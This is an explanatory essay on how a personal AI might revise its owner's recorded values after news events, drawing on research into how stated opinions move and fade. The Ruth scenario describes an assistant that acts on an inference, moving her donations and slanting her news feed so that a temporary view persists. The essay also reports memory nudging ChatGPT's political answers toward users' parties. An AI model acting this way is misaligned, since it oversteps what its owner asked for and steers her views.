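# Should a personal AI update its owner's values after major news events?

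## What does it mean for a personal AI to update its owner's values?

A personal AI is a software assistant that works for one person over months or years and keeps a record of that person. Current ones run on large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce language. A personal AI answers questions and may also read its owner's email, choose which news to show her, write letters in her name and spend money within limits she has set. To do this well, it needs some idea of what she cares about. Its record has to change when she changes her mind, and the hard cases come after major news events, such as a terrorist attack or the outbreak of a war. In the days after such an event, many people voice views on policy that they would not have voiced a week earlier. Some still hold those views years later, and others drop them by the next month.

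A personal AI keeps a record of its owner's values and opinions, called the value profile, and consults it when it advises or acts. An event-triggered update is a change the AI makes to this profile because of a major news event, or because of what the owner said or did just after it.

### How assistants keep a record of their owners

The closest thing most people have to a personal AI in late 2026 is a consumer chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. About half of US adults use one, up from a third in 2024, according to survey figures in States United's *AI and Elections*. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a February survey of 5,119 adults that 13% use chatbots to get news. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant that keeps talking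 with the user while a background agent carries out longer jobs, asks the user questions or requests permission, and delivers the result.

*It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) describes how a developer can fit a personal AI to one user. The user can mention something relevant in a request, or write standing instructions that are added to every request. The developer can store notes and summaries from earlier conversations for use in later ones. In user modelling, other AI models summarise a person's behaviour as a string of numbers, which the main model receives with the request. A developer could also retrain the model itself on one person's data, which Sampson and Bogen thought conceivable but unusual.

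For most products, updating a value profile only changes some stored text and leaves the model as it was. Written notes have the advantage that the owner can read them. Sampson and Bogen point out that with a compressed profile, it can be hard even to tell which traits the system has captured.

Much of the note-taking in ChatGPT has passed from the user to the software. The first version of its memory, released in April 2024, mostly saved a detail when the user gave a strong cue, such as asking it to remember a trip, according to OpenAI's product announcement *Dreaming*. Since April 2025, a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming has searched past chats and recorded what seems useful without being asked, and in 2026 OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's memory on top of it. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT holds, though OpenAI warns that the summary leaves some things out. Dreaming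 also revises entries as time passes, so a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. This works well for travel because software can tell when a trip's end date has passed, but a remark about police powers has no end date.

Values can get into the record in the same incidental way. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) tests long-running assistants with simulated users whose profiles include core values and privacy awareness. The assistant can learn an item in the profile only when the user discloses it in conversation. Other research systems, including *TransMem* (2026) and *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), deal specifically with preferences that change. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which every interaction alters the model of the user, and the altered model steers the agent's next step. For example, ChatGPT may use remembered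 details to word a web search query, which can change the results.

ChatGPT's memory can shift its political advice toward the user's own party, though so far the effect looks small. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from a Princeton University study of 160 ChatGPT users in five states, run in the last days before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Each participant asked their own account the same questions, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, who did not know which answers had used memory, rated each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from Democratic to Republican. With memory on, answers moved toward the participant's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is on the order of a tenth of a point. The researchers did not tell ChatGPT anyone's party, so any knowledge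 of it must have come from earlier use of the account.

Single cases can look much more dramatic. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer the judges rated neutral when memory was off, and one that recommended the Democratic candidate when it was on. But ChatGPT words its answers differently every time, so one such pair is weak evidence that memory made the difference. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

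### Voting with a chatbot in 2026

Estimates of how many Americans asked chatbots about the election vary widely with the wording of the question. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites surveys that put the share of adults who have used AI for election information at 8% and 40%. caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% of all respondents and 21% of those under 35 said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates.

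Conversation logs are firmer evidence of what people asked, at least for Claude. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% contained a request to be told whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day more than 5% concerned elections or voting. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters usually know little about those contests, so the assistant's picture of what they care about probably has more influence on their choices.

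Some voters have told chatbots a good deal about their politics. Robert Siebelink, a Californian facing 61 candidates for governor, uploaded his ballot to Claude and asked which candidates best fitted his values. He finished in under half an hour, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026). NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement, and that he is on the left on immigration and refugees. If memory is on, a voter who does this has given the chatbot a fair part of a value profile in one evening. Johnson called ChatGPT a people pleaser. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may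 select material that pushes voters further in the direction they already lean.

### Ruth and the surveillance bill

Ruth is an imaginary owner who has used the same assistant for three years. Every morning it picks a dozen news stories for her. It drafts letters to her representative in Congress, which she reviews and sends. It also divides $100 a month among charities according to what it knows of her priorities. For most of the three years, $40 of that has gone to a civil-liberties group that opposes police camera networks. Then terrorists attack a railway station in a city she knows well. Two days later she tells the assistant that she now favours far wider police surveillance.

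Ruth's sentence could reflect a change in the facts, her opinion or her values. The facts have changed, since the attack has happened and she has learned (or thinks she has learned) something about how the attackers escaped notice. Her opinion has changed too. An opinion is what a person says or shows they think about a particular policy, person or event at a given time. A value is a general standard, such as fairness or security, that a person uses to judge many cases, and it is much less clear whether Ruth's values have changed.

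Some invented numbers make the difference easier to see. Say that Ruth judges a surveillance measure by how much safety she thinks it brings, *b*, and how much liberty she thinks it costs, *c*, both on a scale from 0 to 10. Her values are the weights she puts on the two, 0.4 on safety and 0.6 on liberty:

support = 0.4*b* − 0.6*c*

Before the attack she puts *b* at 4 and *c* at 5. Her support is 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4, so she is against. After the attack she reads that the attackers had met for weeks in places without cameras, and she raises *b* to 9. Her support is now 3.6 − 3.0 = 0.6, so she is in favour. Her weights are unchanged, so her new opinion comes from applying the same values to a new fact.

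Suppose instead that her estimates stay at 4 and 5, but the attack changes her weights to 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on liberty. The sum is 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4, so she is again in favour and might say the same sentence to her assistant.

The difference shows up if an inquiry later finds that the police had the attackers' names all along and that more cameras would have added nothing. *b* then drops back to 4, and Ruth opposes wider surveillance again if she has kept her old weights, but still wants it if her weights have changed. New weights would also affect her views on matters unrelated to the attack. For a plan to put cameras in school corridors, where she puts *b* at 3 and *c* at 4, her support is −1.2 under the old weights and 0.2 under the new ones. An assistant that hears her remark about the police and writes "puts security before privacy" into the profile is therefore guessing that her weights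 have changed, and that guess will affect its advice about schools.

Nobody has such numbers in their head, and the border between a broad opinion and a value is blurry. The belief that the state should not watch people without cause, for example, could count as either. But an assistant has to write down something, and it matters a good deal whether it writes down an opinion or a value.

Suppose the assistant rewrites the profile that same evening, and by summer Ruth is back to her old view. In the meantime, it has moved the $40 to a group campaigning for a surveillance bill. It has also drafted a letter asking her representative to vote for the bill, which she sent in the mood of that week, and the vote has taken place. Her morning news now has more stories about threats and fewer about police misuse of cameras. The news may be the most awkward part, because Ruth now sees fewer of the reasons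 that would have brought her back, so an update that assumed her change was lasting can help make it last.

Suppose, on the other hand, that Ruth still means what she said two years later, but the assistant has treated it as a passing reaction. Her $40 still goes to a group that is in court to block the cameras she wants, and the letters the assistant drafts argue for a position she has given up. She can correct the letters because she reads them before they go out, but the donations run without her, and she can't notice a news story that never reached her. She told the assistant what she thought and it made no difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the assistant works for her. There is a serious argument that it should simply follow her present views.

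### Instructions and inferences

It also matters what Ruth asked for. If she says "write to my representative and ask her to back the bill", the assistant can write that one letter without changing her profile. She edits the profile herself if she says "from now on, put safety ahead of privacy in everything you do for me". In the example she only stated an opinion, so if the assistant moves her donations or changes her news because of it, it is acting on an inference. The inference would be even weaker if she had said nothing and only read fifteen articles about the attack.

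Existing products only partly keep this distinction. OpenAI describes custom instructions as direct guidance from the user, and it stores saved memories separately from what ChatGPT derives from past chats. But saved memories can include both details the user asked ChatGPT to keep and details ChatGPT saved because they seemed useful. An entry such as "supports wider police surveillance" could read the same whether Ruth had dictated it or ChatGPT had inferred it. ChatGPT can list some of the chats, files and emails behind a response, which would help her trace the entry, though OpenAI says the list may not show everything that shaped the answer. Sampson and Bogen note more generally that users may not be aware of when and how a system is personalising its output.

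If an owner gives an explicit standing order two days after an attack, that settles what the assistant should do now, but not entirely how long the order should stay in force.

The assistant could handle Ruth's remark in three broad ways. It could update at once, taking what she says now as its guide to what she wants. It could never update because of an event, leaving the profile unchanged until it has evidence from something other than the event or her reaction to it. Or it could update with damping, meaning any rule that reduces or delays a new observation's effect on the profile. Her remark would then count for a little at first and for more if she keeps to it.

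## Why do people's stated opinions move when news breaks?

The weight Ruth's remark deserves depends on what produced it. Political scientists have long studied a general form of this problem by asking the same people the same survey questions several times. Many people change their answers, often in periods when nothing dramatic has happened.

### Unstable answers in ordinary times

Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, used interviews with the same Americans, repeated about every two years over four years. A large part of the public gave answers that changed more between interviews than they should have if each person had a settled belief, however eccentric. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on the questions and picked an answer out of politeness, more or less at random.

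*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives a typical later example. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia. Zaller and Feldman sorted the answers into four groups: cooperate, get tougher, in the middle and unsure. Only about half of the people were in the same group both times, compared with about 30% expected by chance. About 13% switched between cooperating and getting tougher. Yet support for cooperation barely moved, from 41% in January to 43% in June, so anyone who saw only the totals would have thought that hardly anybody had changed their answer.

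People's answers can also depend heavily on the question asked just before. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked another group whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, and 73% of that group were then willing to let the communist reporters in.

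Random guessing can't explain a jump like that, and it doesn't explain everyone who changes their answer. In May 1987 a teacher told interviewers emphatically that the government should spend more on services, because the country faced an educational crisis. A month later the same teacher wanted cuts, because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools. The teacher plainly had opinions and wasn't just guessing. Some researchers would attribute the change to measurement error, meaning that the teacher had one steady attitude that a vague survey question captured badly. Zaller and Feldman think instead that the teacher held both views throughout, and that a different one came to mind each time.

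### The receive-accept-sample model

Zaller and Feldman call any reason a person has to favour one side of an issue a "consideration". A thought about waste at the Pentagon, for example, is a consideration against higher defence spending. They assume that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller (1992) developed this idea into the receive-accept-sample model, a fuller account of how people turn news into opinions.

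A person first has to receive a message, by coming across it and understanding it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. She then accepts the message or resists it. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a teaching summary, people tend to resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only when they know enough to notice the clash. Someone who doesn't know that a plan for wider police powers comes from a party she distrusts may accept an argument for it that she would otherwise dismiss. Whatever she accepts joins her stock of considerations.

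The last step comes when somebody asks for her opinion. Only some of the considerations in her stock come to mind, and those she has thought about recently are more likely to. Her answer is roughly their average. She may average over many considerations if she has thought hard about the issue, or rely on the first one that occurs to her if she is hurrying through a long questionnaire.

Zaller and Feldman tested parts of this with a survey that reached 457 people in May 1987, 360 of whom it reached again in June. The questions concerned job guarantees, aid to Black Americans and the level of government services. Half the participants answered first and then said what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of them, depending on the issue, showed some sign of being torn. The other half talked about the issue before answering, and about three quarters of them showed such signs. People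 apparently hold more opposing thoughts than they use when they answer survey questions normally.

The thoughts also matched the answers fairly well. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the correlation averaged about 0.7 for people who answered first and 0.4 for people who talked first. The higher figure may overstate the support for the model, since people who have just answered tend to find reasons that fit their answer. Zaller and Feldman did not treat the correlations as proof that the thoughts caused the answers. They also mentioned a rival view from psychology, that people mostly recall a judgment they formed earlier rather than build a new one each time.

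### How news can change an answer without changing a belief

Major news can affect this process in two ways. It brings new messages, some of which people accept. It also raises the issue's salience (its current prominence in the news and in a person's mind), which makes some old considerations easier to recall.

Some more invented numbers for Ruth show how much recall alone can change her answer. Suppose she holds ten considerations on police surveillance, four in favour of more of it and six against. When someone asks her opinion, she recalls three of the ten and takes the side that most of them support. In an ordinary week, all ten are equally likely to come to mind. If each consideration in favour counts as +1 and each one against as −1, the three she recalls average −0.2 over many askings. She will still say she is in favour one time in three, even though her considerations haven't changed.

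After the attack, the news is full of victims and suspects. Each of the four considerations in favour is now three times as likely to come to mind as each of the six against. The average rises to about +0.27, and the chance that Ruth says she is in favour rises from 33% to 72%. She still has the same ten considerations. When the coverage dies down and all ten are equally easy to recall again, the chance goes back to 33%.

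Suppose she has also accepted two new considerations, for example that the attackers met in places without cameras and that the police had too few officers to follow them. If these are as fresh in her mind as the other four, the chance that she says she is in favour just after the attack is 84%. When the coverage fades, she has six considerations on each side and the chance settles at 50%, so about a third of the original jump has lasted.

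Two days after the attack, Ruth would probably say the same sentence to her assistant in both cases, so the assistant can't tell from that sentence alone whether her view will return fully or only partly to what it was. It might learn more from her reasons. In the first case, she would have opposed wider surveillance even that week if she had stopped to think of all ten considerations. The assistant also has some influence on which considerations come to mind, since it picked the dozen stories she read that morning.

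The model simplifies how real people behave, and Zaller later narrowed his claims for it. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, he still thinks the model is sound. But he says the book gave too much weight to the positions that leaders can get people to state in surveys, and too little to opinions that leaders cannot easily shape and that people may be unable to put into words when an interviewer asks. Ruth's three years of giving to a civil-liberties group may reflect such an opinion, and if so, her donations are better evidence of it than a remark made in a bad week.

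### Cues from party leaders

Party leaders often say within hours of an attack what they think should be done about it. Such statements are elite cues, which are signals from a party, politician or other leader about which position their supporters should take. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2023), in *Putting partisan influence into political context*, describe the two usual explanations of why supporters respond to them. One is that politics is complicated, and a party's position saves people the work of studying each policy. The other is that the party is part of who they are, so they look for reasons to stay in line with it, because changing one opinion is much easier than changing parties.

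Party cues have a moderate effect in most experiments. In *Party over Pocketbook?*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) use an experiment by Clifford, Leeper and Rainey on 48 policy issues as their benchmark. Participants who learned their party's position were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree with it. On issues where most participants already knew the position, the effect was only about 3 points.

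Part of the effect disappears quickly. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt told Americans where Donald Trump and Barack Obama stood on issues such as whether Congress should audit the Federal Reserve. Learning these positions moved opinions by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Among the 773 people who completed both surveys, about half of that effect remained three days later. The remaining effect was at least as large among participants who had not given an opinion in the first survey, so it did not come only from people repeating their earlier answers.

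When voters agree with their party, it is hard to tell without an experiment whether they adopted its position or chose the party because they already agreed. Panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly, can help separate the two. Gabriel Lenz used them in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) to see what voters did when an issue became prominent in a campaign. He found that they seldom switched to the candidate who shared their view. More often, they stayed with their candidate and adopted that candidate's position after learning it.

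### Two reversals in Denmark

The best test would be a case in which a party suddenly reverses its position just after researchers have surveyed its voters, which takes some luck. After the financial crisis of 2008, the Danish political scientist Rune Slothuus guessed that the parties would soon propose welfare cuts, so he asked a representative panel of Danes about a range of possible cuts before any party had suggested them.

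Two of his guesses were right. For *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed the panel five times in 2010 and 2011, while the governing Liberal Party changed its position on two well-established programmes. First it cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two, with the support of the Danish People's Party, which had also changed its position. Then the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, proposed abolishing the early retirement pension in his 2011 New Year's speech.

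Aarhus University's *When parties change their position, voters follow* gives the results on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is full support for the cut. Among voters of the two parties that changed position, support for shortening unemployment benefit rose from 0.57 in March and April 2010 to 0.71 after the reversal. Their support for abolishing the early retirement pension rose from 0.69 to 0.87 after the speech. Voters of other parties kept their opinions. Slothuus and Bisgaard estimate the effect at around 15 percentage points on both issues, compared with similar people whose party had not changed position.

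This is strong evidence that the reversals caused the change. Slothuus and Bisgaard asked the same people before and after, so the averages can't have risen just because opponents of the cuts left the party. In one of the two cases, less than two months passed between the surveys, which left little time for anything else to change people's opinions.

However, the averages were above the midpoint before either reversal, so many of these voters already leaned toward the cuts and only had to lean further. Slothuus and Bisgaard report that others did go from opposing the cuts to supporting them. They also describe the effect as durable, but half of the effect in Tappin and Hewitt's experiment disappeared within three days. One plausible reason is that a real party keeps repeating its position and arguing for it.

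### Voters whose own money was at stake

Finnish voters followed a centre-left government in much the same way. In December 2020 it decided to abolish the "retirement tube", which let older unemployed people draw earnings-related benefits until they retired. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, had by chance asked 2,106 people about abolishing it that September, and 1,701 of them answered again the following February. Support for abolition rose by 13.3% among government voters (0.4 points on a four-point scale) and by 4.3% among opposition voters.

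Government voters changed their opinions by similar amounts whether they placed themselves on the left, in the centre or on the right. Workers aged 55 to 63, who might have needed the benefit themselves, shifted about as much as everyone else. Part of the rise in support may be acceptance of a settled decision, because the second questionnaire, unlike the first, stated that parliament had approved the reform. However, opposition voters read the same wording and shifted much less.

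Party cues may soften a demand more often than they reverse it. In spring 2018, Danish public employees were in a bitter dispute over pay and working conditions, and their employers, led by local politicians, had announced a lockout of 250,000 people. For *Party over Pocketbook?*, Slothuus and Bisgaard surveyed 1,628 public employees who supported the Social Democrats, the Liberals or their allies. Some read questions that mentioned no party, while others read that either the Social Democrats or the Liberals had sided with the employers.

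Without a party cue, Social Democratic voters' support for the unions was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.72 among those who read that their own party had sided with the employers, and 0.84 among those who read that the Liberals had. Of those who read about the Liberals, 32% strongly supported the unions on every question, compared with only 9% of those who read about their own party. The cue from their own party weakened their support for the unions, but hardly any of them sided with the employers. The effect on Liberal voters was similar but smaller.

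An assistant that records only "for" or "against" would miss this kind of change. It could also mistake a softer tone for a change of sides.

### When voters go their own way

Norwegian voters changed their views a good deal during a fierce debate over banning street begging, but mostly not toward their parties' positions. Nordø (2021), in *Do Voters Follow?*, surveyed 892 Norwegians four times between November 2013 and March 2015, while the government tried to pass the ban. Few newspapers covered the issue at the start, but coverage was massive by the end. If voters take their positions from their parties, supporters of the parties behind the ban should have come to support it more as the parties' positions became better known, and supporters of the other parties should have turned against it.

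Support for the ban fell in both groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, it went from 0.83 to 0.72 among voters of the parties that wanted the ban and from 0.61 to 0.45 among voters of the opposing parties. Because the second group's support fell more, the gap between them grew by about seven percentage points over the whole process. Nordø treats the wider gap as a real but modest effect of party cues.

The panel also recorded a reversal like the Danish ones. In January 2015 the government proposed a national ban that would also punish people who helped organised beggars. Many Norwegians thought this meant they could face charges for offering a beggar money, food or shelter. After two weeks of heated debate the small Center Party withdrew its support, and the proposal failed. Five weeks later, support for a ban had dropped by about 10 points among Center Party voters, but it had also dropped by 7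 points among voters of the two governing parties, which still wanted the ban.

The 3-point difference could easily be chance, since only 71 people in this part of the analysis had voted for the Center Party. Judging by the p-value Nordø reports, the margin of error is about 6.5 points in either direction. The result is therefore consistent with a cue effect of the size usual in experiments, but not with one as large as in Denmark.

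Nordø suspects that the public debate moved both groups. Most people can understand without a party's help what is wrong with punishing someone for giving a beggar a meal. In experiments reported in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock gave people information about a policy along with party politicians' positions on it, and the information affected their opinions at least as much as these party cues did. Bullock adds that in ordinary life people rarely have even a little information about a policy. Cues may therefore have most of the influence on opinions about technical matters that few voters have read about, such as the exact powers in a surveillance bill.

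### Venezuela and Iran

One of the largest recent jumps in stated opinion came after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, in January 2026. According to YouGov, 44% of Republicans supported overthrowing him before the capture and 78% did afterwards. This does not necessarily mean that a third of the party adopted President Trump's position within days.

The two figures can't show how any one Republican's answer changed, because YouGov polled separate samples of the public at different times. If the samples represent the same population, at least 34% of Republicans changed their answer. The share could in principle be as high as 78%, if everyone who had not supported overthrowing Maduro came to support it and half of the earlier supporters stopped supporting it. The Russia question from 1980 shows that such hidden changes are common. Some people who disliked the operation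 may also have stopped calling themselves Republicans, which would change the group being polled.

The figures also can't show why people changed their answers. Trump's decision was a very strong cue to Republicans, but the operation's outcome also became known. Before January people were asked about a risky operation that might fail, and afterwards about one that had already removed Maduro. A Republican who had always wanted him gone, and whose only worry was a long war, could have changed her answer without paying any attention to Trump.

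Polls taken around the US attack on Iran on February 28, 2026 give better reason to suspect cues, because the parties moved apart. Just after the attack, YouGov asked about "the U.S. using military force to overthrow the government of Iran". A week earlier, it had asked a similar question about overthrowing Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. The share in favour minus the share against rose from +39 to +50 among Republicans, but fell from −52 to −64 among Democrats and from −17 to −27 among independents. All three groups had heard the same news, so the news alone doesn't explain why they moved in opposite directions. Values may explain some of the difference, since people who weigh the costs of war differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same attack. The change in wording may also have contributed.

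Opinion within each party shifted by ten points or more that week, but national support rose only from 29% to 32% and opposition from 39% to 45%. An assistant that used national polls to guess how its owner felt about the attack would have found little movement.

### Following a leader can be sensible

An opinion that follows a party leader isn't necessarily worth less than others, so a personal AI shouldn't discount it for that reason alone. Most people can't study every policy, and they have to rely on somebody. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) describe parties as opinion leaders to whom citizens turn for help in judging complicated policies. Ruth has no time to read a two-hundred-page surveillance bill. If her senator has spent ten years on civil liberties, has staff who have read the bill, and now supports it, her support may be as well founded as her trust in her doctor. Slothuus himself thinks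 that the Danish voters were not following blindly and that their parties had informed them about the issues.

This defence works only when the leader knows more than the voter, wants roughly what she wants on the issue, and is honest. Slothuus says that parties can manipulate citizens as well as inform them. His example is Trump, who without any evidence convinced many Republicans that the 2020 election result was misleading.

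The evidence on how critically people follow their parties is mixed. The public employees in Denmark kept to their own side of the dispute, and the Norwegians turned against the ban whatever their party said. But in Finland, neither ideology nor a personal stake made a visible difference to how far voters moved. Perhaps the same person follows her party closely on one issue and hardly at all on another. Polls like these don't measure whether she would approve of having followed it if she thought the matter through.

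This gives Ruth's assistant no reason to ignore what she says. If she supports the bill because her senator does, she still supports it, and a letter about the bill should say so. But her support is poor evidence that her values have changed, because the senator's endorsement could have won her over even if she weighs safety and liberty just as she did before.

The entry "supports the surveillance bill since her senator endorsed it" would be more careful than "puts security before privacy", because it shows the assistant what might change Ruth's mind. Many Danish voters changed their opinions within months when their party reversed its position, so Ruth may well change hers again if her senator does, or if she stops trusting him. If she supports the bill because of what she read about the missing cameras, a later inquiry's findings should matter more to her than anything the senator does.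 The assistant often won't know which reason applies, and she may not be sure herself, since people are not always good at telling what changed their minds. It can at least record whether she mentioned the senator, the cameras or no reason.

A personal AI should be even more careful about changing Ruth's profile because of what people like her are doing. If it knows her party, it could predict after an attack that she will follow the party's leaders, and update her profile before she has said anything. But the Danish effect of 15 points is an average on a scale from 0 to 1, and it could come from everyone moving a little or from a minority moving a lot. Even after the jump in support for Maduro's overthrow, 22% of Republicans did not say they supported it.

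## How quickly do the effects of news and persuasion fade?

If news coverage or a party leader changed Ruth's answer, her assistant needs some idea of how long the change will last. Researchers usually study this by showing a message to people picked at random, asking their opinion straight away, and asking again days or weeks later without repeating the message. A comparison group answers the same questions without seeing the message. If the people who saw it are 10 points more favourable than the comparison group at first and 4 points more favourable ten days later, 40% of the effect remains. Some researchers instead report a half-life, the time it takes for half of an effect to disappear.

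The results vary widely. One advertisement lost its effect within a day of going off the air, while a set of graphs about capital punishment kept nearly all of its effect for ten days.

### Campaign advertising

Television advertising has some of the shortest-lived effects. In January 2006, when Governor Rick Perry of Texas was running for re-election, researchers randomly chose when his advertisements would start in 18 of the state's media markets. Interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011, *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*). The television ads improved Perry's standing by 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when they ran, but their effect on opinion in the following week was −0.17 points, effectively zero, according to a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, *The Persuasive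 Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*.

The main ad contained few facts or arguments. It showed landscapes and ordinary Texans while Perry talked about his pride in the state. Gerber and colleagues think such ads work by priming, or bringing certain thoughts to mind for a while without changing what people believe.

Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013), in *How Quickly We Forget*, matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign with the ads that had run in each person's area up to the day of the interview. They estimated that the ads' effect had a half-life of about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, the half-life was only one to two days, and they found no sign of a lasting effect. Candidates decide where to advertise, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. But the presidential ads had no visible effect on people who said they never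 watched television news, which suggests that the method picks up the influence of television.

The four-day figure is also less exact than it sounds, because the half-life depends on which curve is fitted to the data. The estimate is 2 days with a curve in which the effect drops steeply and then levels off, and 11 days with one in which it shrinks by the same share every day. Hill and colleagues prefer the first curve because it fits slightly better.

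Even short-lived opinions affected how people voted. In county results from 2000, an ad shown the day before the election had about 28 times as much influence as one shown during the preceding six weeks.

### Articles and arguments

Written arguments tend to have longer-lasting effects. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, analyzed 18 experiments, mostly replications of other researchers' work, in which participants answered the same questions again about ten days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained. Fifteen of the experiments used workers from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and three used a nationally representative panel.

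The results behind that average vary widely. People who read research on whether capital punishment deters crime kept 93% of the change in their views. Asking about gun control in terms of either public safety or individual rights had a strong effect on the answers at first and none ten days later. In the experiment closest to Ruth's case, people received arguments and facts about the Patriot Act, the law that widened surveillance after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and 61% of the effect remained.

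Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) describe in full one of the 18 experiments, which continued for a month, in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. They assigned 3,567 Mechanical Turk workers to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. The pieces took libertarian positions, such as support for a flat tax, and moved opinion by 0.4 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. After ten days 52% of the effect remained, and after thirty days 50%.

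If the effect had halved every ten days, only 12.5% would have remained by day 30. Instead, part of it seems to have faded within ten days, while the rest hardly faded at all. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the pieces temporarily brought some of readers' existing thoughts to mind and also gave them information they retained.

Coppock and colleagues did not survey anyone after day 30, and effects measured over longer periods are mostly much smaller. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that conversations with AI persuaders had kept 14% of their effect five to ten months later. Coppock and colleagues also think their estimates may be an upper bound, since people outside an experiment can skip an article they expect to dislike, and many will read a reply from the other side. Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian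 think tank. Cato paid the participants, and its scholars wrote four of the five pieces, but it had agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found.

### A week after Fox News or MSNBC

News from partisan channels can also affect opinion for days. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) conclude from three experiments that a single short article or clip can influence opinion for up to a week. In one experiment, 3,367 people watched an MSNBC or Fox News clip about breaking up large technology companies, or a video about making a chicken sandwich. They then chose which of nine listed companies regulators should break up.

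People who saw the MSNBC clip chose an average of 0.49 more companies than those who saw the sandwich video, and a week later they chose 0.23 more, or 47% of the original effect. The Fox clip lowered the number by 0.31 at first and by 0.11 a week later, or 37% of the original effect. That later difference could easily be due to chance. Only about half of the participants came back for the second survey.

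The two experiments with written articles gave less consistent results. On technology companies, the effect of the MSNBC articles was at least as large after a week as at first, while the effect of the Fox articles had almost disappeared. On legalizing marijuana, a Fox article still had an effect two weeks later, but an MSNBC article had no clear effect even at the start. Across the three experiments, some effects lasted a week, but the results don't support any particular rate of fading.

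Baum and colleagues also tested whether effects build up as people see more partisan news. Two articles did not clearly move opinion more than one, but each combination of articles had at most 148 readers, far too few to settle the question. They calculate that even if a second Fox article were as persuasive as the first, the simplest adequate experiment would need about 12,000 people.

### Information and framing

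Coppock expected information to have more lasting effects than framing, which means presenting an issue so that one side stands out. Like Zaller, he treats an answer as a weighted sum of a person's considerations. If someone's answer is 0.5*a* + 0.2*b*, where *a* and *b* are two considerations, a frame might raise the weight on *a* from 0.5 to 0.8. If the weight falls back to 0.6 after ten days, a third of the effect remains. Information adds a new consideration, say 0.3*c*. If its weight falls to 0.2, two thirds of the effect remains.

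Coppock made these numbers up to show why a new consideration might outlast a change of emphasis. To test the idea, he sorted his 18 experiments into three groups by how well he expected their effects to last. After ten days, the group he expected to do worst kept 18% of its initial effect, the middle group kept 34%, and the group he expected to do best kept 58%. The size of the initial effect made no visible difference to how much of it survived.

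The gap between the two lower groups depends on one experiment, in which people learned what economists agree on. Coppock gave precise estimates more weight, and this experiment accounts for about 85% of the weight in the lowest group. Without it, that group would have kept about 37%, slightly more than the middle one. It is also debatable whether an expert consensus counts as framing, since most people learn something new from it.

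The five experiments in the best group stand out, and all of them gave people substantial information. But Coppock registered predictions in advance for only ten experiments, none of them in this group. For the Patriot Act experiment, he already knew that the effects had lasted in the original version.

### Thoughtful and passing attention

People also differ in how they process the same message. Hill and colleagues think that most people respond to political ads much as Zaller's model describes, forming an opinion only when asked, so an ad stops affecting them once they forget it. Someone who thinks about a message as it arrives may instead update a running judgment, which can outlast her memory of the message.

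Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Milton Lodge and colleagues in which people read the positions of invented candidates and rated the candidates later. The ratings reflected all the positions, including those people could no longer recall, so they had apparently updated their opinions as they read. But when Mitchell presented one position a week, people's ratings mostly followed the latest one. News about a real issue also arrives bit by bit, so Mitchell's result is probably the better guide to how Ruth will respond to it.

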